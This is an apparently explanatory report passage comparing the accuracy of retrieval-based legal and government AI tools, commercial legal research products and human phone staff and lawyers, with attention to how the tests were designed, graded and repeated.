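The more elaborate designs added little overall. A system that arranges summaries in a tree averaged 0.711 and plain embedding search 0.691, while one of the two systems built on graphs of related entities scored only 0.542. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also used a popular metric to measure the semantic similarity between the answers and the references. Scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.91 for every system at every level, even where the judge accepted only one answer in seven. A wrong deadline in an otherwise identical sentence would barely lower such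 a score.

### Commercial legal research tools

These experiments used systems that researchers assembled themselves. Commercial products have larger collections and more engineering behind them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested three of them on questions about US law: Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two products from Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, but each of the three products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. All three did better than GPT-4 without legal documents. According to Das and colleagues, the most common failure in the study was citing a real source that did not support the statement.

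The products and their underlying models have changed since 2024, so these rates are out of date. They are still useful as a warning about vendors' claims and as an example of human grading that did not treat the existence of a citation as proof.

A more recent test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, includes a human baseline. Six law firms helped write 200 questions of the kind they research in practice. In July 2025 the company tested three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and ChatGPT with web search on these questions. Lawyers experienced in research answered the same questions over two weeks, using any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

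| Measure | AI products | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 74% to 78% | 69% |
| Accuracy alone | 78% to 81% | Lower than every AI product |

The weighted score gives 50% to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the cited sources and 10% to presentation. It is an average of marks, so a score of 78% does not mean that 78% of the answers were right. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the legal products' average. The legal products' advantage was in their sources, for which they scored six points higher.

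The lawyers received lower marks than the AI products but fewer zero scores. Vals AI explains that the lawyers' short answers often earned partial credit because they left out elements of the reference answer, so the lower marks do not show that the lawyers got the law wrong more often. A partner may prefer a short answer to a simple question, such as whether a filing is due on Friday.

Two of the published comparisons are inconsistent. The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. Over 200 questions, those margins would give the AI products an overall lead of about 21 points, but the published scores differ by only 5 to 9 points. At least one of the margins must have been calculated differently.

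The average score was 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT's score did not drop. The search was also easier than it would be in practice because each question specified which jurisdiction's law to search. The test did not include the follow-up questions a careful user would ask.

The choice of participants may have raised the results. Vals AI let each vendor withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Vendors that expect a bad score have the most reason to withdraw. Vals AI also discloses that at least one of the participants is its customer.

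### Government chatbots and phone lines

Tax agencies answer many compliance questions from the public, and Canada has tested both the staff and the software that answer them. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, auditors from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada called the agency's phone staff 167 times between February and May 2025 with general questions about tax and benefits.

| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
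|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The auditors also asked Charlie, the agency's website chatbot at the time, six questions. It answered two correctly, while other public AI tools answered five, according to a passage of the audit that a member of parliament read out in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*. Six questions are too few to rank the tools, because a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if they were equally good.

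In November 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) replaced its tax chatbot, Charlie, with a generative version. According to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, an article on the site Unpublished, the agency told parliament that pre-release tests suggested an accuracy of about 90%, but that without a full review of the transcripts it could not say how many live questions the chatbot had answered correctly. The agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that users asked the chatbot more than 657,000 tax questions from February 23 to April 30, 2026. If the pre-release rate held, about 66,000 of the answers were wrong.

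The chatbot's 90% accuracy cannot be compared directly with the phone staff's 17%, because the two figures come from different questions and different examiners. The agency tested its own chatbot before release, while outside auditors chose the questions for the phone staff and checked the replies. A fair comparison would require asking both the same questions and having the same people grade the answers.

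There is better evidence for Canada's other public assistant, AI Answers, which uses government web pages to answer questions about federal services, from work permits to pensions. In one public trial, experts working with government departments checked answers to 800 questions and found 95% of the English answers and 94% of the French ones accurate (Canadian Digital Service, 2025). In a second trial, real users asked 2,866 questions over 16.5 days. Experts evaluated the answers to 994 of them and again found 95% accurate (Canada.ca, 2025). If those 994 were a random sample, the true rate would probably be within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%.

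These are the only results here based on a large number of the public's own questions, and they are higher than most of the others. This is probably because many such questions are about how to sign in, which form to use or where to apply, and the answer is on one web page. A question about whether an exemption covers a particular firm is closer to the harder tests, where scores are much lower.

### Where the tests agree

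Retrieval helps most when the model has not already learned the text. It raised accuracy from zero on the new ENISA guidance and improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the radio rules by about 12 points, but it did not measurably improve Opus 4.6's accuracy on the ISO standard. The ObliQA result appears to be an exception only because RePASs measures the difference poorly.

Models also make mistakes when they have the right text. GPT-4o missed about a quarter of the radio questions even though the search had usually succeeded by the researchers' measure, and both models in the security test rejected the right ENISA clause in nearly half of the cases where they had it. Hariri and Ho found the same problem with state unemployment laws. Scores in both FinDoc-RAG and the Vals AI test were lower when an answer had to combine several sources, as it must when a question involves a rule, its exemption and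 a definition.

Several of these tests used older or smaller models, which limits some conclusions more than others. The ObliQA control used seven-billion-parameter models, the radio test's best-known model was GPT-4o, and the tests of commercial products date from 2024 and July 2025. Current models would probably do better on multiple choice and on combining facts, but they would not make up for a search that misses the relevant provision. When the search was weak, the two strongest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.6, scored almost the same.

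Most of the experiments also used questions that a language model had written from the source documents. As with ObliQA, this makes both search and answering easier than they would be with questions from staff. The experiments that used security risks, law firms' questions or the public's questions to AI Answers don't have this problem.

On repetition, the record is thin:

| Test | What counted as right | Repetition |
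|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi rules | Support and obligation coverage | None reported |
| Radio regulations | The correct option | Several runs, published as an average |
| GDPR and civil code | Claims in a reference answer | One run |
| Security standards | The expert's clause | One run |
| Bank documents | A model's comparison with a reference answer | The grading three times, the answers once |
| US legal research | Marks from lawyers and librarians | At least three submissions, one published score |

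The radio test comes closest to measuring repeatability. Its standard error of 0.8 points shows that GPT-4o's average with retrieval hardly moved between runs, but individual answers can change while the average stays steady. If a system averages 70.9% over three runs, the share of questions it answers correctly every time can be anywhere from 12.7%, if each wrong answer falls on a different question, to 70.9%, if it gets the same questions right in every run. In the first case, an officer who asks a question once cannot tell whether that run answered it correctly.
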